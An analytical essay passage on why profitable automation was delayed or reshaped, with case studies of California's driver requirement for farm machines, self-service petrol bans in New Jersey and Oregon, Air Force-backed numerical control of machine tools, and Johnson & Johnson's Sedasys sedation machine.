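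Both sides may be right. Taking the driver off the tractor protects the driver, but it could endanger nearby pickers if the machine doesn't detect them reliably. Nobody has measured the risk to pickers in California, so the board cannot weigh it against the risk to drivers.

In 2026 the farm coalition took its case past the board to the governor's office and the leaders of the legislature, according to California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026). The result was a compromise that would have let farms throughout the state use driverless equipment if they reported on its use, including any injuries and workers it displaced. The reports on displaced workers would have given the state information about jobs, which the safety board has no power to consider.

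On 31 August the legislature passed its final employment bill of the session without the compromise, leaving the rule unchanged for the third time since 2018. California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) blames union opposition. The Farm Bureau sponsored the effort to change the rule and is not neutral, but the unions had opposed every earlier change.

### What the rule costs, and what other states do

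According to the California Farm Bureau, California is the only state that prohibits driverless machines on farms. The prohibition does not apply to parks, sports fields or roadsides, where similar vehicles work without a driver. Federal safety rules do not mention driverless farm machines. Kernazitskas searched other states' regulations in 2019 and found no requirements for them. Tim Bucher, the head of Agtonomy, says his company operates freely everywhere else. Some states offer incentives.

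Suppose a grower pays a driver $25 an hour and runs a sprayer for 1,000 hours a year. If one person can instead watch ten sprayers, as with the Kingsburg machine, each sprayer saves $22,500 a year in labour, worth about $150,000 over ten years at 8% interest. A driver requirement would remove that saving. The wage and hours are hypothetical, but a saving of that size could easily decide whether a grower buys the machine.

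Since 2024, however, the rule has reduced that saving only a little for sprayers, because growers keep workers out of an orchard while they spray it. It most affects machines that have to work among people, such as the carts that carry trays of grapes and berries away from the pickers. The lack of evidence about collisions also matters most for these machines.

The industry's account of the savings weakens its case against the rule. Its leaders told Western Livestock Journal that the return often comes from using fuel, pesticides and other materials more precisely, not from saving labour. If so, a California grower can get much of that return by using the same software with a driver aboard. Bucher also said that he had seen no fall in the need for labour in states that use Agtonomy's technology, which suggests that the driver requirement costs growers less than the example above implies.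 The manufacturers' evidence from other states is mainly that the machines are allowed there, and they have not shown that farms there have adopted them widely.

*The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong* (Quinton, 2026) reports that UC Davis researchers found that farm automation changes how people work without displacing them. This may be true of today's tractors, which leave most fruit picking to people. But the tomato harvester, also built at UC Davis, did the picking itself, and the tomato pickers of the 1960s lost their jobs to it.

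## Self-service petrol in New Jersey and Oregon

Self-service petrol stations save on wages by having customers pump their own petrol instead of paying attendants to do it. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, while almost all stations in the rest of the country adopted it. Oregon allowed it statewide in 2023, but New Jersey still bans it.

### A cheap station in Hackensack

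New Jersey's legislature acted against a business that was already open, whereas California required a driver on farm machines decades before anyone sold a driverless tractor. In January 1949 Irving Reingold and Philip Stark began running a self-service station in Hackensack under safety rules set by the local fire chief. They charged about four cents a gallon less than nearby stations. Petrol then cost 21.9 cents a gallon, according to the economics blog econlife (2026).

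The ban took effect on 28 May. The text, reprinted in the New Jersey Superior Court's *Reingold v. Harper* (1950), barred stations from letting customers work a pump, required a full working day of supervised practice for anyone who worked one, and set fines of $10 to $200. Reingold and Stark sued, saying they would have to employ at least four more men a day.

The state's Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Reingold v. Harper*, Heher (1951) acknowledged that station operators had sponsored the law, and that a law meant merely to stop cheaper petrol would be invalid. But legislators had heard evidence about smoking, spills and sparks from static electricity, and the majority would not second-guess them. Justice Wachenfeld, dissenting, pointed out that the only expert at the legislative hearing knew of no serious fire at California's self-service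 stations. That witness, an oil company engineer, had opposed banning supervised self-service stations before they had been tried.

Dealers lobbied for similar laws across the country. According to a history by Robert Bradley, reprinted on the free-market energy blog MasterResource, dealer associations sought bans from 1948 with support from the Teamsters. The American Automobile Association (AAA), insurers and several city fire marshals opposed the bans. The American Society of Planning Officials' *Self-Service Gasoline Stations* (1950) listed 14 states with bans and dismissed every objection to self-service except safety. Insurers had charged self-service stations 50% more for liability cover since December 1948, but had reportedly dropped the surcharge by March 1950. Insurers would have paid for any extra fires, so their dropping the surcharge is better evidence about the danger than the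 dealers' warnings.

The State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling* dates the state's rule to 1951 and gives safety and jobs as the reasons. Bradley and the planners both list Oregon among the states with earlier bans, so the 1951 law may have confirmed an existing restriction. In later legislative hearing minutes, a sponsor of repeal complained that lawmakers had acted "quickly and with little consideration".

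The dealers probably feared the size of the new stations more than their lack of attendants. In 1950 the average self-service station sold about 150,000 gallons a month, while a conventional one sold 14,000 to 22,000. Male employees earned $260 a month under union contracts. If Reingold and Stark sold the average amount, hiring four more men would have cost them less than a cent a gallon, so most of their four-cent discount must have come from something other than saved wages, probably high volume and cheap bulk purchases.

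### How self-service spread elsewhere

Twenty-three states still barred self-service in 1968. By 1992, self-service accounted for close to 80% of petrol sales nationwide, and only New Jersey and Oregon still had statewide bans, according to Johnson and Romeo's *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (2000). Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) found in *Customer-Employee Substitution* that the share of stations offering self-service rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1992.

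Remote control helped self-service spread, because a cashier could switch pumps on and off from a central point. Card payment at the pump came too late to explain the spread. The earliest plan for it that Basker and colleagues found dates from 1983, and ten years later even the leading installer, Mobil, had card readers in fewer than a quarter of its stations. Basker and colleagues suggest that the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979 made drivers keener to save a few cents, and that newer cars needed fewer checks of oil and belts. Stations also adopted self-service more often where the minimum wage was higher, which suggests labour costs mattered.

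Basker and colleagues used about 150,000 station records from the censuses of 1977 to 1992 to estimate how much labour self-service saved. They estimated the number of employees per gallon for full service and for self-service, allowing for shops, repair work and differences between stations. Self-service needed about three quarters as many attendants as full service, so a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed three instead of four.

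Petrol stations record the volume they sell, so economists can measure their productivity as gallons sold per employee, but this measure leaves out the work customers do when they serve themselves. By 1992 it overstated output per worker by about 20% at petrol-only stations in places without a ban on self-service.

Attendants lost work to self-service, but total employment at places selling petrol rose from about 721,000 in 1977 to 922,000 in 1997, because stations added convenience stores and stayed open longer.

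### What an attendant costs

A station worker earned about $14,000 a year in 1992 dollars, so the fourth attendant at the station selling 700,000 gallons a year cost two cents a gallon. At an assumed cost of $20 an hour today, the same attendant working 34 hours a week would cost $35,400 a year, or five cents a gallon.

Johnson and Romeo predicted how much petrol New Jersey and Oregon would have sold by self-service without their bans, and estimated that the bans raised retail margins by three to five cents a gallon. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis (2012) compared Oregon with Washington and arrived at the same range, which it regarded as an upper bound.

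The best evidence comes from Oregon, which allowed self-service in its less populous counties in 2018. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, compared the change in prices there with the change where the rules stayed the same, and found that prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon. In his summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Melo said he expected a larger effect in cities and in New Jersey.

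When Oregon extended self-service petrol to the rest of the state in 2023, the AAA expected no fall in prices, according to the East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023). Drivers could easily miss a four-cent saving when refinery shutdowns and taxes move the price by much more.

The table applies Melo's figure to New Jersey. The state total assumes sales of four billion gallons a year. The figure for one driver is a third of the $90 a year that Reason's *Study* gives for a household with three drivers.

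| Who pays | Gallons | Cost at 4.4 cents a gallon |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, one fill-up | 10.5 | 46 cents |
| One driver, one year | about 680 | $30 |
| Customers of one station, one year | 700,000 | $30,800 |
| All New Jersey drivers, one year | 4 billion | $176 million |

The economist Robert Scott estimated that the ban accounted for 14,000 jobs in New Jersey and 8,000 in Oregon, according to *Pulling Up to the Pump*, a student essay that won a prize in 2023. If New Jersey drivers pay $176 million a year for 14,000 jobs, each job costs them about $12,600 a year. That is far less than a full-time attendant's wage, so many of those jobs must be part-time or would exist without the ban. If the ban requires one extra attendant per 700,000 gallons, it keeps about 5,700 full-time jobs, which cost drivers about $31,000 each a year.

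Most of the money probably reaches the attendants, and drivers get a service in return. Partly for this reason, Scott (2007) argued in *Fill'er Up* that the bans might bring social benefits without raising prices. Later evidence contradicts him on prices but not on the benefits.

### Why the bans lasted

Petrol is a local product, and the bans sent little business to other states because a driver would save only 46 cents by filling up there. Oregon drivers had even less reason to leave because Washington's fuel tax was higher. In 2023 it was 49.4 cents a gallon, compared with 38 cents in Oregon, a difference more than twice the estimated cost of the ban. Some business went instead to cardlocks within Oregon, which are unattended pumps intended for commercial customers. One legislator told an Oregon Legislature hearing that his constituents used them for personal as well as commercial fuel,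 at a rate of about 70%.

Station owners had less reason to fight the ban than the price difference suggests, because repeal was worth much less to an owner than an exemption would have been. The only station offering self-service would take customers from its rivals, as Reingold and Stark did. If every station could offer it, competition would pass most of the saving on to drivers.

Many independent dealers also leased their stations from the big oil companies and feared that those companies would use self-service to drive them out. But Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave small stations little protection. In Oregon, a group that included fuel suppliers, retailers and a would-be seller of self-service pumps challenged the law on constitutional grounds. An appeal court rejected their case in 1989, according to notes on the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 480.340*.

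Most drivers supported the ban, even though they paid for it. In November 1982 Oregon voters rejected self-service by 597,970 to 440,824, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 4 (1982)*. Disabled people had a particular interest in keeping the ban. At a later Oregon Legislature hearing, a representative of paralysed veterans said that in other states he could not travel alone unless he paid exorbitant prices for help.

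The prices that Basker and colleagues collected support his complaint. In 1982 stations elsewhere charged about 7% more for full service, or 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars. For a typical pump, the extra revenue was three to six times the labour cost. Under a ban everyone pays a few cents for the attendant, which lowers the price for people who need help and raises it for everyone else.

A New Jersey senator introduced a bill to repeal the ban on self-service, the *Motor Fuels Self Service Dispensing Act* (Graves, 1988), but the legislature restated the ban the next year. In its findings, the legislature cited fire, fumes, crime and the higher price of full service for poorer drivers. It also found no conclusive evidence that self-service would bring a lasting price cut, a position that was easier to defend before Johnson and Romeo, and Melo, published their estimates. These findings remain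 in the *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (New Jersey Legislature, 2023).

Governors of both parties have met resistance to changing the law, and in 2019 Governor Phil Murphy called repealing it "political suicide", according to Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament*. Politicians would find it hard to advertise the saving from repeal, which is about a tenth of the state's fuel tax. That tax will be 48.1 cents a gallon from January 2027, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *New Jersey gas tax to drop 1 cent per gallon* (2026).

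### Oregon's change of mind

Oregon first loosened its ban on self-service where attendants were hardest to provide. In 2015 lawmakers let stations in low-population counties offer self-service between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. because they feared travellers would run out of fuel in remote areas, according to Associated Press' *Oregon May Catch Up with Country and End Self Serve Ban*. In 2018 the state allowed it at any hour in counties with up to 40,000 people. Some stations there offered self-service all day, and others only at night.

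By then the Oregon Gasoline Dealers Association, whose members had once depended on the ban, had changed sides, and it testified for repeal at a legislative hearing. According to *Can Oregonians Safely Pump Gas?* (Stites, 2023), a 2021 study found that 63% of Oregonians supported self-service, although some station owners still objected on safety grounds.

Governor Tina Kotek signed Oregon's statewide self-service law in 2023, and it took effect immediately. Stations in 20 rural counties can offer self-service at any time. Stations in the 16 most populous counties can offer it alongside full service, but must keep at least one person available to pump petrol. The staffing requirement that replaced the ban there preserves some of the attendants' jobs and the service that disabled drivers wanted.

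Within months an Oregon union asked for self-service to end, saying that it had put people out of work and made stations more dangerous. Opponents also filed an initiative to require attendants again, but it did not reach the ballot (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Require Gas Pump Attendants Initiative (2024)*).

New Jersey is now the only state with a ban on self-service petrol. Its dealers are also divided over it, according to CSP Daily News, because owners who sell coffee instead of repairing cars struggle to find attendants. In a Monmouth poll, a slight majority of residents would accept self-service if every station also had to offer full service. Without that guarantee, 60% would keep the ban. Oregon's law for its populous counties is close to that compromise, so New Jersey could follow.

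### Whether the case is too small to matter

Self-service petrol was clearly profitable, since it took most of the market wherever it was legal. Yet New Jersey has kept it out for 77 years, and Oregon kept it out of its cities for 72. These bans count against the broad claim that firms will adopt any machine that pays. They don't count against the strongest claim made by the founders of Mechanize, which covers only technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. A determinist could also dismiss the bans because so little money was at stake.

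New Jersey's stations already have pumps that customers could operate, so the capital cost K in the adoption test is close to zero. If only one station could drop an attendant, it would save $35,400 a year, a present value of about $240,000 over ten years at 8% interest.

The ban also has effects that the price of petrol doesn't reflect. Vandegrift and Bisti (2001), in *The Economic Effects of New Jersey's Self-Serve Operations Ban*, studied a random sample of stations in one New Jersey county and found that the ban led to fewer pumps and favoured repair shops over convenience stores. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blames the ban for keeping out Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of large travel stops. Drivers may not notice the absence of stations that were never built, so this effect is even less visible than the few cents a gallon.

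The objection is right that the result has limits. If the ban cost ten times as much, it would add $4.60 to each fill-up and cost each driver about $300 a year. More drivers would then cross into Pennsylvania for petrol, and many who now like the service would probably vote against it.

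## Computer-controlled machine tools and the design they displaced

After 1945, American machine shops could choose between two kinds of automation. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape, and most shops use theirs to make small batches of many different parts. An automatic version therefore has to switch easily from one part to the next. Engineers managed this by storing the cutter's movements on a tape, which the shop could change for each part.

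In record-playback, a skilled machinist made one part while the machine recorded the motions on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer made the tape by writing the part's geometry as numbers. Numerical control displaced record-playback, and the historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011) that this was due more to Air Force money and managers' wish to control the shop floor than to cost. If he is right, the case counts against the form claim, because an outside buyer determined which kind of automation firms used.

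### Two ways to make one plate

Suppose a shop needs 50 flat aluminium plates, each with one corner rounded to a radius of three-quarters of an inch.

With record-playback, a machinist reads the drawing, clamps a blank to a milling machine, and chooses the cutter, its speed and how fast the metal moves past it. The machinist starts the recorder and cuts along the edges, using a stylus that follows a template to guide the cutter round the corner. Sensors turn the machine's movements into signals on magnetic tape. The machinist measures the plate and re-records any bad cut. For the other 49 plates, somebody clamps a blank in place and plays the tape, and motors repeat the movements.

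With numerical control, a programmer in an office works from the same drawing and calculates the path of the cutter's centre. The centre of a half-inch cutter must stay a quarter of an inch outside the plate, so it rounds the corner on a one-inch radius. Early programs broke curves into straight segments. A straight cut across an angle θ misses an arc of radius r by up to r(1 − cos(θ/2)), so this quarter-circle needs 18 segments to stay within a thousandth of an inch. The programmer adds speeds and feed rates, and a computer or a clerk punches the numbers into paper tape. The operator tests the tape on the machine, the programmer corrects any mistakes, and the machine cuts all 50 plates.

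Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that repeats a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose makers worked out its punched cards from a drawing on squared paper. In record-playback, the machinist holds the knowledge and has to make a new recording for each new part. In numerical control, the programmer has to foresee everything a machinist would notice while cutting. Most designers of both systems overlooked that someone on the shop floor still has to step in when a tool wears or a blank is uneven.

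Record-playback's developers sold it as a way to employ fewer machinists, since one person's tape could run many machines. A manager at General Electric (GE), which built one of the first systems, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists".

### What the Air Force bought

John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, persuaded the Air Force in 1949 to pay for a milling machine controlled by numbers. He subcontracted most of the research to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated the machine in 1952. Faster aircraft needed wing sections with skins of varying thickness and stiffeners cut from the same piece of metal, and these sections were slow and expensive to machine.

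The new machine attracted very little private money. According to Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, invested its own. In 1955 the Air Force was about to stockpile large template-following milling machines, but supporters of numerical control within the service had the specification changed. The Air Force ordered 63 numerically controlled machines and paid to convert another 42, at a time when no more than three such systems existed. It put the machines in its contractors' factories and paid the firms to learn to use them. By 1959 military spending on numerical control had reached at least $62 million.

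Public money had also developed the tomato harvester, but growers had to buy the harvesters themselves. For machine tools, the government was also the customer. The Air Force cut the contractor's capital cost (K in the adoption test) to about zero for one design and left it unchanged for the other. Many of its contracts paid firms their costs plus a fee, so firms had little reason to care how much the machine saved.

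The Air Force also influenced how people programmed the machines. It wanted any contractor to be able to run any other's programs in an emergency, and the aircraft industry adopted a single language, APT, which MIT staff had designed. APT could direct a cutter along five axes, three of travel and two of tilt. It needed large computers and skilled mathematicians, and one designer of control systems put its cost at $33 million or more. The aircraft industry's committee liked a rival system that ran on small computers, but the Air Force did little to support such systems. By 1971 small firms needed numerical control to bid on aircraft work, because the large contractors were replacing drawings with punched cards.

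### The projects that firms dropped

Noble traces a series of attempts to let people make tapes at the machine or by tracing a part.

| Project | How it made a tape | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| GE, from 1947 | Recorded the motions of a machinist or a stylus | Customers showed little interest, and GE stopped promoting it around 1950 |
| Giddings and Lewis, wing-skin mill for Lockheed, 1951 | Recorded a stylus following a template | The builder switched to calculated tapes in 1953 |
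| Gisholt, a lathe maker, from 1952 | Recorded motions at the machine or on a separate unit | A reorganisation in 1961, then a takeover by Giddings and Lewis |
| Warner and Swasey, 1957 | Stored each good cut when the operator pressed a button | The firm had switched to standard controls from GE and Bendix by 1965 |
| Ford, 1972 | Traced a model of a car part with a probe | Managers stopped the trial |

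Labour relations were bitter when GE began its project. A strike had closed its plants in 1946, and 15,000 union members had walked out at Schenectady, New York, where the engineers worked. GE did not tell the union about the machine. A GE engineer who worked on both designs later explained that managers preferred numerical control because they could write down what they wanted and did not have to "argue". When Noble asked two shop managers in Connecticut why operators did not write their own programs, they gave technical reasons. He answered each one, and eventually one of the managers admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

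The clearest evidence that managers put control ahead of cost comes from Ford. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's Dearborn tool and die shop, taught two machinists to write simple numerical programs with a calculator. For three typical parts, their programs cost a fifth as much as those from the company's computer office and took a quarter of the time. The shop used Kuhn's method for about 18 months. Then the United Auto Workers demanded that programming remain its members' work, and Ford went back to having its computer office write the programs.

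This account comes from Kuhn, whose method lost. Three parts with straight cuts are also weak evidence about car bodies, which are full of curves. Ford may have expected that giving the union control of programming would cost more in later negotiations than the cheaper tapes would save. In that case, the decision would still have been about power over the work, but Ford would not necessarily have expected to lose money by it.

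Industrial robots are a useful comparison because the Air Force did not create the market for them. The first ones used record-playback, in which a worker guided the arm through a job while it recorded the movements. Unimation, the first manufacturer, sold its first robot to General Motors in 1961. Its founder, Joseph Engelberger, had considered numerical control in 1959 and found it far too expensive. He recalled that managers often objected to workers programming the robots, as they had with machine tools, but firms bought them anyway. Managers' wish for control therefore did not keep firms from using record-playback where numerical control cost much more and nobody subsidised it.

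### How slowly private firms followed

In 1958 the business magazine *Dun's Review* predicted that half of all machine tools made in 1963 would be numerically controlled. A 1973 trade survey found that fewer than 1% of the machine tools in use were numerically controlled. In 1971 there were about 5,000 numerically controlled machines that could cut curves, and aircraft and related firms owned well over 90% of them. That year, 95% of small businesses in the industry had no numerically controlled machines.

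According to Noble, the first users' machines stood idle about 80% of the time in 1959 because they broke down or had no finished tapes to run. Some smaller firms that bought them without a subsidy went bankrupt. In the 1960s, cheaper machines that drilled holes at fixed points or cut in straight lines outsold those that cut curves by about ten to one. Ralph Cross, a machine-tool builder, had estimated in 1957 that simple machines would meet 90% of industry's requirements.

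These figures support Noble's point that the design the Air Force paid for was too expensive for most shops, so private demand alone was unlikely to have produced it in the 1950s. They do not show that record-playback would have sold, because most small firms never had the chance to buy it.

### The critics' case

The main technical objection to record-playback is that it could repeat only what a machinist, or a stylus on a template, could already do. Noble concedes that it could not meet the Air Force's requirements for cutting along four and five axes. Numerical control also promised larger savings on templates and on the jigs and fixtures that hold and guide the work. The engineers who watched GE's demonstrations also complained that the system copied any error in the template and added the error of its motors twice, once in recording and once in playback. They objected too that it could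 not yet record slowly and play back fast, and that making a tape tied up a production machine.

The Air Force's purchases partly answer the objection about complex surfaces, because only 5 of the 105 machines worked along five axes and the other 100 worked along three. The Air Force had first specified template-guided machines for the stockpile, and a recorder could have used the same templates. GE's engineers said their system could handle three axes, but they had demonstrated it only on a two-axis lathe. The Air Force was divided. Thomas Edwards, its first monitor of the MIT project, pushed for record-playback because he thought it was cheaper and simpler, and he left in frustration.

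Historians also criticised the book's method. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that most academic reviews were favourable but that the labour historian David Brody, writing in *Science*, attacked the book as dogmatic. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but thought Noble neglected economic explanations and basic chronology.

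GE gave up promoting record-playback about two years before MIT demonstrated its machine and five years before the Air Force's large order. This weakens part of the argument, because the order cannot explain GE's decision. The order probably explains why nobody returned to record-playback, though, since GE and a partner later supplied the controls for 55 of the 105 machines. The economic explanation is harder to test. Noble says that firms rarely checked whether a machine had paid for itself, so neither he nor his critics can show what the two designs would have saved.

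Another objection is that cheaper computers would have led firms to choose numerical control anyway. Record-playback's great advantage was that a shop could use it without a computer or a programmer, and that mattered less each year as computing became cheaper. A numerical program is also easier to alter. If a customer wants the corner of the plate rounded to one inch instead of three-quarters, a programmer changes a number and the computer recalculates the path, while a machinist using record-playback has to cut and record a new plate. This argument is strong for the 1980s and later, but it does much less to explain a choice that firms made in the 1950s, when a program for a complex part could take weeks to write.

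### Simpler controls and the people who program them

Machine-tool builders in West Germany and Japan did not have the US Air Force as a customer. A German manufacturer told Noble that American military contracts and the APT programme were closed to German firms, and that German customers did not want a system that needed a big computer. German builders therefore developed cheaper machines that were easier to program. By 1972 about 90% of Japanese machines used a simple motor that needed no feedback to check its position, a design that the inventor Albert Thomas had failed to sell in the United States. In 1973 the Japanese company Fanuc made more numerically controlled machines for ordinary commercial customers than all American builders combined.

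David Gossard, an engineer at MIT, developed a screen on which a machinist turned cranks or knobs to "cut" a simulated part while the system wrote the tape. In his tests, machinists with no programming experience learned to make finished tapes in a few hours. He never got enough backing to develop the system further, and in 1980 he was surprised to learn that some Japanese shops had adapted the method.

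The Japanese and German machines were still numerically controlled. Their builders had never depended on the American military and chose the same principle, though only after the United States had spent years developing it. They changed its cost and complexity, and American customers turned to foreign builders. American imports of machine tools quadrupled between 1960 and 1975, and by 1978 the United States imported more of them than it exported.

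Cheaper controls also reached small American shops. Plants with fewer than 100 employees had 22% of the country's numerically controlled equipment in 1973 and about 40% in 1983, judging by a survey that the journalist James Fallows cited in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. In that survey, plants with more than 100 employees had the other 60%. They also had 60% of all machine tools, so numerical control was no longer concentrated in larger plants.

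Fallows was answering B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tool-and-die business, who wrote that experienced machinists in small shops planned the cutting themselves and that numerical control had given them better tools. Kuttner had never seen a shop change over to numerical control successfully without such a machinist in charge. He was wrong that small shops owned about 90% of the machines, but he knew the work firsthand, and his account fits the spread of the cheaper equipment.

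The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed larger American shops in the late 1960s and found that there, by contrast, planning and control had moved from the floor to the office. A 1968 British study by Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept control of the whole process and their old pay scale only where they used record-playback or set the program by hand. He expected employers to eventually take that work away from them. In Norway, according to lecture notes on Noble's essay, the law required employers to work with unions on new technology, and firms trained operators as programmers. Norwegian firms also used numerical control, so the design did not determine who wrote the programs.

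*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that American industries more exposed to computer-controlled machine tools between 1970 and 2010 raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Union members were shielded from the job losses. The study did not measure who programmed the machines.

As a buyer, the Air Force had the most influence on the kind of numerical control that Americans built in the 1950s and 1960s. Its purchases made the machines elaborate and expensive, and makers of simpler ones had no comparable support. It had less influence on the choice between recording and programming, because record-playback already had trouble finding customers in 1950 and cheap computers would probably have displaced it within a few decades. The machines were no longer concentrated in large plants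 by 1983, some 28 years after the Air Force's order, but a machinist who started work in 1955 could have spent most of a career before that changed.

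## A sedation machine withdrawn from American hospitals

Sedasys was a machine that sedated patients for examinations of the bowel and stomach. Johnson & Johnson began work on it in 2000, won approval to sell it in the United States in 2013 and gave it up in 2016. The machine could have saved American health insurers hundreds of dollars a patient, but they paid hospitals nothing extra for using it. The Air Force, by contrast, paid its contractors to install machine tools that nobody had shown would save money.

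In a colonoscopy, a gastroenterologist passes a camera through the patient's colon, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). Before the Sedasys machine, a nurse could sedate the patient with midazolam and a painkiller under the gastroenterologist's orders, or an anaesthesiologist or specialist nurse could give propofol, which wears off much faster. Propofol's label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia, because too much can stop a patient's breathing. Anaesthesia services for colonoscopies cost an estimated $1.1 billion in 2009. Sedasys let the gastroenterologist and an ordinary nurse give propofol themselves.

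### How the machine gave the drug

The gastroenterologist chose a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from that rate and the patient's weight, pumped it in over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the initial continuous rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram a minute, or 6 milligrams a minute for an 80-kilogram patient. The nurse could raise the rate once every three minutes and give a small extra dose every 90 seconds.

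Sensors measured the patient's blood oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. To check that the patient was responsive, the machine used a recorded voice and a vibrating handset to prompt them every few minutes to squeeze the handset. If the patient squeezed late or not at all, the machine limited any increase in the sedative's infusion rate.

When blood oxygen fell to 92% or breathing slowed too much, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If oxygen fell to 85% or breathing stopped, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also increased the flow of oxygen to the patient. An abnormal heart rate or blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because the drug might not be the cause.

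Johnson & Johnson's machine monitored patients and could lower or stop the dose, but could not raise it. People still decided how much sedation a patient needed.

### The trial and the regulator

The main trial enrolled 1,000 adults at eight American sites in 2007, excluding people with diagnosed sleep apnoea or severe obesity. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to Sedasys or to midazolam with a painkiller, and everyone knew which one the patient was getting. The main measure was a score combining how often, how far and for how long blood oxygen fell below 90%.

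| Result | Sedasys | Midazolam and painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Patients with low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Minutes to recover, colonoscopy | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |

In examinations of the stomach and gullet (upper endoscopies), patients also recovered faster with Sedasys, but the difference in oxygen scores was not statistically significant. The last row of the table represents only 12 patients on Sedasys and 5 on midazolam, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthesia professional giving propofol, so it could not show whether the machine was as safe as the people it might replace.

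In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions, but the FDA refused approval in 2010. It judged that, given the cases of unexpectedly deep sedation, letting more kinds of staff give propofol was not justified. It also found that no clinical study had tested whether the company's training would prepare those staff to handle such cases. *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, reports that the company appealed.

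The American Society of Anesthesiologists had raised safety objections with the panel, and Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the society supported the FDA's refusal. When approval later looked likely, the society stopped trying to block the machine and pressed for restrictive guidelines.

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies in adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. The approval covered only light to moderate sedation. It required special training, a team member whose only duty was the sedation, and an anaesthesia professional on site and immediately available.

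Johnson & Johnson could have had the last condition removed by completing two more studies. The first would enrol 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the condition in place. The second would enrol 7,430 patients, and the condition would stay after two rescues by an anaesthesia professional. If one patient in 1,000 needed rescuing, the second study would be expected to find about seven cases, so finding none or one would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. As with Europe's smart cockpit, the evidence was to come from use with a backup still in place.

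After the approval, the society set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned to meet the company to discuss supervision, training and the further studies, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. It later issued guidance for anaesthesiologists whose hospitals adopted such machines.

### Who paid and who saved

Sales began cautiously in the autumn of 2014, with a first rollout to four hospitals: Virginia Mason in Seattle, ProMedica Toledo in Ohio, Loma Linda in California and Rhode Island Hospital. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a procedure, while an anaesthesia professional cost $600 to $2,000, according to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2016). By that comparison the machine was profitable, but most of the saving did not go to the hospitals that had to buy it.

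Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia services company, explained the reason to AORN. An insurer typically pays the hospital and the gastroenterologist a fixed amount that covers the procedure and any sedation equipment, supplies and drugs. An anaesthesia professional who gives propofol bills the insurer separately. Nobody could bill that separate fee for Sedasys, and the hospital had to pay for the machine's disposable parts out of its fixed amount.

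| Effect per procedure of switching to Sedasys | From an anaesthesia professional | From a nurse giving midazolam |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Saves $600–2,000 | No change |
| Hospital | Pays $150–200 more | Pays $150–200 more, but patients recover faster |
| Anaesthesia professional | Loses the fee | No change |
| Everyone together, except the anaesthesia professional | Saves $400–1,850 | Depends on the value of faster recovery |

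In the adoption test, S is the saving to the firm that decides whether to automate. Suppose an endoscopy centre does 3,000 procedures a year, all with an anaesthesia professional. Switching to Sedasys would save insurers at least $1.8 million a year but cost the centre at least $450,000, so S would be negative and the centre would refuse the machine even if it were free. If insurers paid the centre an extra $300 per Sedasys procedure, both would gain.

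The FDA's conditions also reduced the saving. Most hospitals already have anaesthesia professionals on site, but a separate endoscopy centre might have had to hire one to meet them. At an invented cost of $2,000 a day, and with 15 procedures a day, that would add about $133 to each procedure and nearly double the cost of using Sedasys. Seven of the eight trial sites were outpatient centres, but the first four customers were all hospitals.

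Hospitals that had been using midazolam could gain from patients' faster recovery with Sedasys. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) reported on 2,677 colonoscopies at Virginia Mason. Patients left the recovery room after an average of 31 minutes, down from 46 the year before, and the hospital saved over $14,000 a month in overtime. But at $150 per procedure, Sedasys would have cost about $33,000 a month for those colonoscopies alone. Five of the researchers had consulted for the manufacturer, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

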